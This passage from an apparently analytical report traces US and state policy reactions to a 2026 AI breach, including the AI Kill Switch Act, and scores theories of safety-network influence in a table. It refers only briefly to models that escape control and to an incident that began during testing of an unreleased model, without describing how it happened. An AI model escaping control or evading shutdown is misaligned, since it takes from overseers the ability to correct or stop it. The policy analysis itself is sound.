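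Congress also reacted to the incident. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. In November a bipartisan group launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. FLI and CAIS do not obviously belong to any of these groups.

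But two days is very little time to devise a law, and the bill's details suggest that its sponsors attached an existing proposal to a new event. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train, at American cloud prices, and requires companies to keep the ability to shut them down. SB 1047 had contained nearly the same threshold and duty. The bill also fits the breach poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

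Lieu was the member of Congress who signed the Extinction statement in 2023, and in January 2027 he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will also be a member. Neither owes his career to CAIS, and Lieu must have been worried about AI before he signed. But when attention to AI returned, people who had joined the campaign in 2023 and 2024 were in a position to use it and had drafts ready.

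California and New York had passed their laws, Illinois had passed its bill, and FLI had published the Pro-Human Declaration before anyone heard of the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain any of them. Other new worries might, such as the suicides after conversations with chatbots in 2025, but those are a poor explanation for laws about catastrophic risk and models that escape control. The most plausible answer is that the alarm of 2026 was mostly new, while many of the remedies and some of the people proposing them were left over from the earlier alarm.

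Experts disagreed about what the new incidents meant. Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology law at Georgetown University, told The National that careless product and test design had caused the problems, not improvements in AI's abilities. He wanted compulsory safety testing and liability, and thought that vague agreements to slow down might do more harm than good. If Congress took his view, it would regulate AI companies without accepting the argument behind either of the 2023 statements.

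The new committees' witnesses and legislation will indicate how much of the network's old influence is left. If the committees of 2027 call independent safety researchers, as senators did in 2023, and use their causal account in legislation, the network will have kept its standing as a source of advice. If they mostly call company heads, security officials and opponents of data centers, the incidents will have renewed political attention to AI without restoring the network's influence.

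### Scoring the predictions

Attention might have revived in July 2026 without help from FLI or CAIS, so a fair score has to be based mainly on what had survived until then. It also has to cover the safety network as a whole, because few of the surviving institutions can be traced to one organization.

| Model | Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Influence lasts where experts helped build institutions | Borne out | Britain's institute outlived the government that founded it and still funds work on control; Bengio's group helped write Europe's code. The American institute is a weaker case |
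| Epistemic communities | Influence based on speeches and summit invitations fades | Borne out | Within 15 months of Bletchley, the summits had turned to investment and opportunity |
| Advocacy networks | Campaigners shut out of one place carry on in others | Borne out | FLI went to states, courts, churches and voters, though with a broader message than extinction |
| Advocacy networks | Influence lasts only while campaigning continues | Contradicted | The British institute and the International AI Safety Report kept working on loss of control without a public campaign to sustain them |
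| Advocacy networks | A single letter without follow-up loses its effect within a couple of years | Untestable | FLI and CAIS both followed up, so nobody can observe what the letters would have done alone |
| Functional actors | Groups lose influence when a government redefines the danger | Borne out | Federal policy turned to the race with China, and the White House opposed even a Republican's safety bill |
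| Functional actors | Neither campaigns nor official posts can preserve influence after that | Contradicted | States passed laws against the president's wishes, and Britain's renamed institute started a fund for alignment research |
| Functional actors | Groups lose their special standing once AI is an ordinary subject of regulation | Untestable | Europe's enforcement powers date from August 2026, and New York's law has yet to take effect |

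The two contradicted predictions are the ones that allow no exceptions, which makes them the easiest to refute. The score for Britain could also change. The institute is only three years old, and a minister who can quickly rename it can also cut its alignment fund.
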